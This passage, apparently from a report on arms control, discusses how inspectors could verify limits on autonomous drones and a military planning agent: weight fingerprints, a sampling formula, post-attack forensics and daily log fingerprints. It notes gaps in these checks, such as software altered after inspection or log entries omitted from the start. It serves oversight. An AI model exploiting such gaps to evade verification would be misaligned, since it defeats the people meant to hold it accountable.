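The CCW has no inspectors. The December 2025 draft asked states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating their own incidents. If a future treaty provided for inspections, some of the proposed limits would be much easier to verify than others.

Physical limits are the easiest to verify. A drone with a ten-minute battery cannot fly for longer than that, and an inspector can measure the battery. A ten-minute limit or a map boundary set in software is weaker evidence, because a technician could change it after the inspector leaves.

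An inspector could also check that drones carry an approved set of weights by comparing digital fingerprints. The number of drones to check depends on how much cheating the inspector wants to be able to catch:

chance of finding a violation = 1 − (1 − share of drones in violation)^(drones checked)

If one drone in ten carries unapproved weights, checking 29 at random gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The check shows only which version the drones carried that day.

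Checking whether that version is predictable enough could take thousands of realistic trials, and the state would have to give inspectors access to the software. It has good reason to refuse, because a leak would help an enemy disguise its ships. Before the September report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data. Inspectors could instead run their tests on the state's computers and leave with only the results and the fingerprint. That would protect the weights, but the inspectors would have to trust computers that the state controls.

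Checks after an attack may be more practical, as Ukrainian experts found when they examined the unencrypted computer in the Russian drone. If a state had filed a fingerprint of its approved weights with a neutral body, investigators could compare it with the fingerprint of the weights in a recovered drone. They could also run any saved camera pictures through the same software. If the recogniser was frozen, rerunning the pictures should come close to reproducing the drone's decision.

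An inspector could learn much less from the planning agent. Its data centre may look the same whether the agent is planning strikes or ordering spare parts, and the approved weights do not show what is in its notes. The best evidence would be a complete log of its instructions, notes, proposals and approvals. The state could lodge a fingerprint of the log every day, which would expose later changes but not entries omitted from the start. No log can establish that the officer foresaw what the agent would do, but it could show whether the officer spent twenty minutes or four seconds on each of the 600 strikes.
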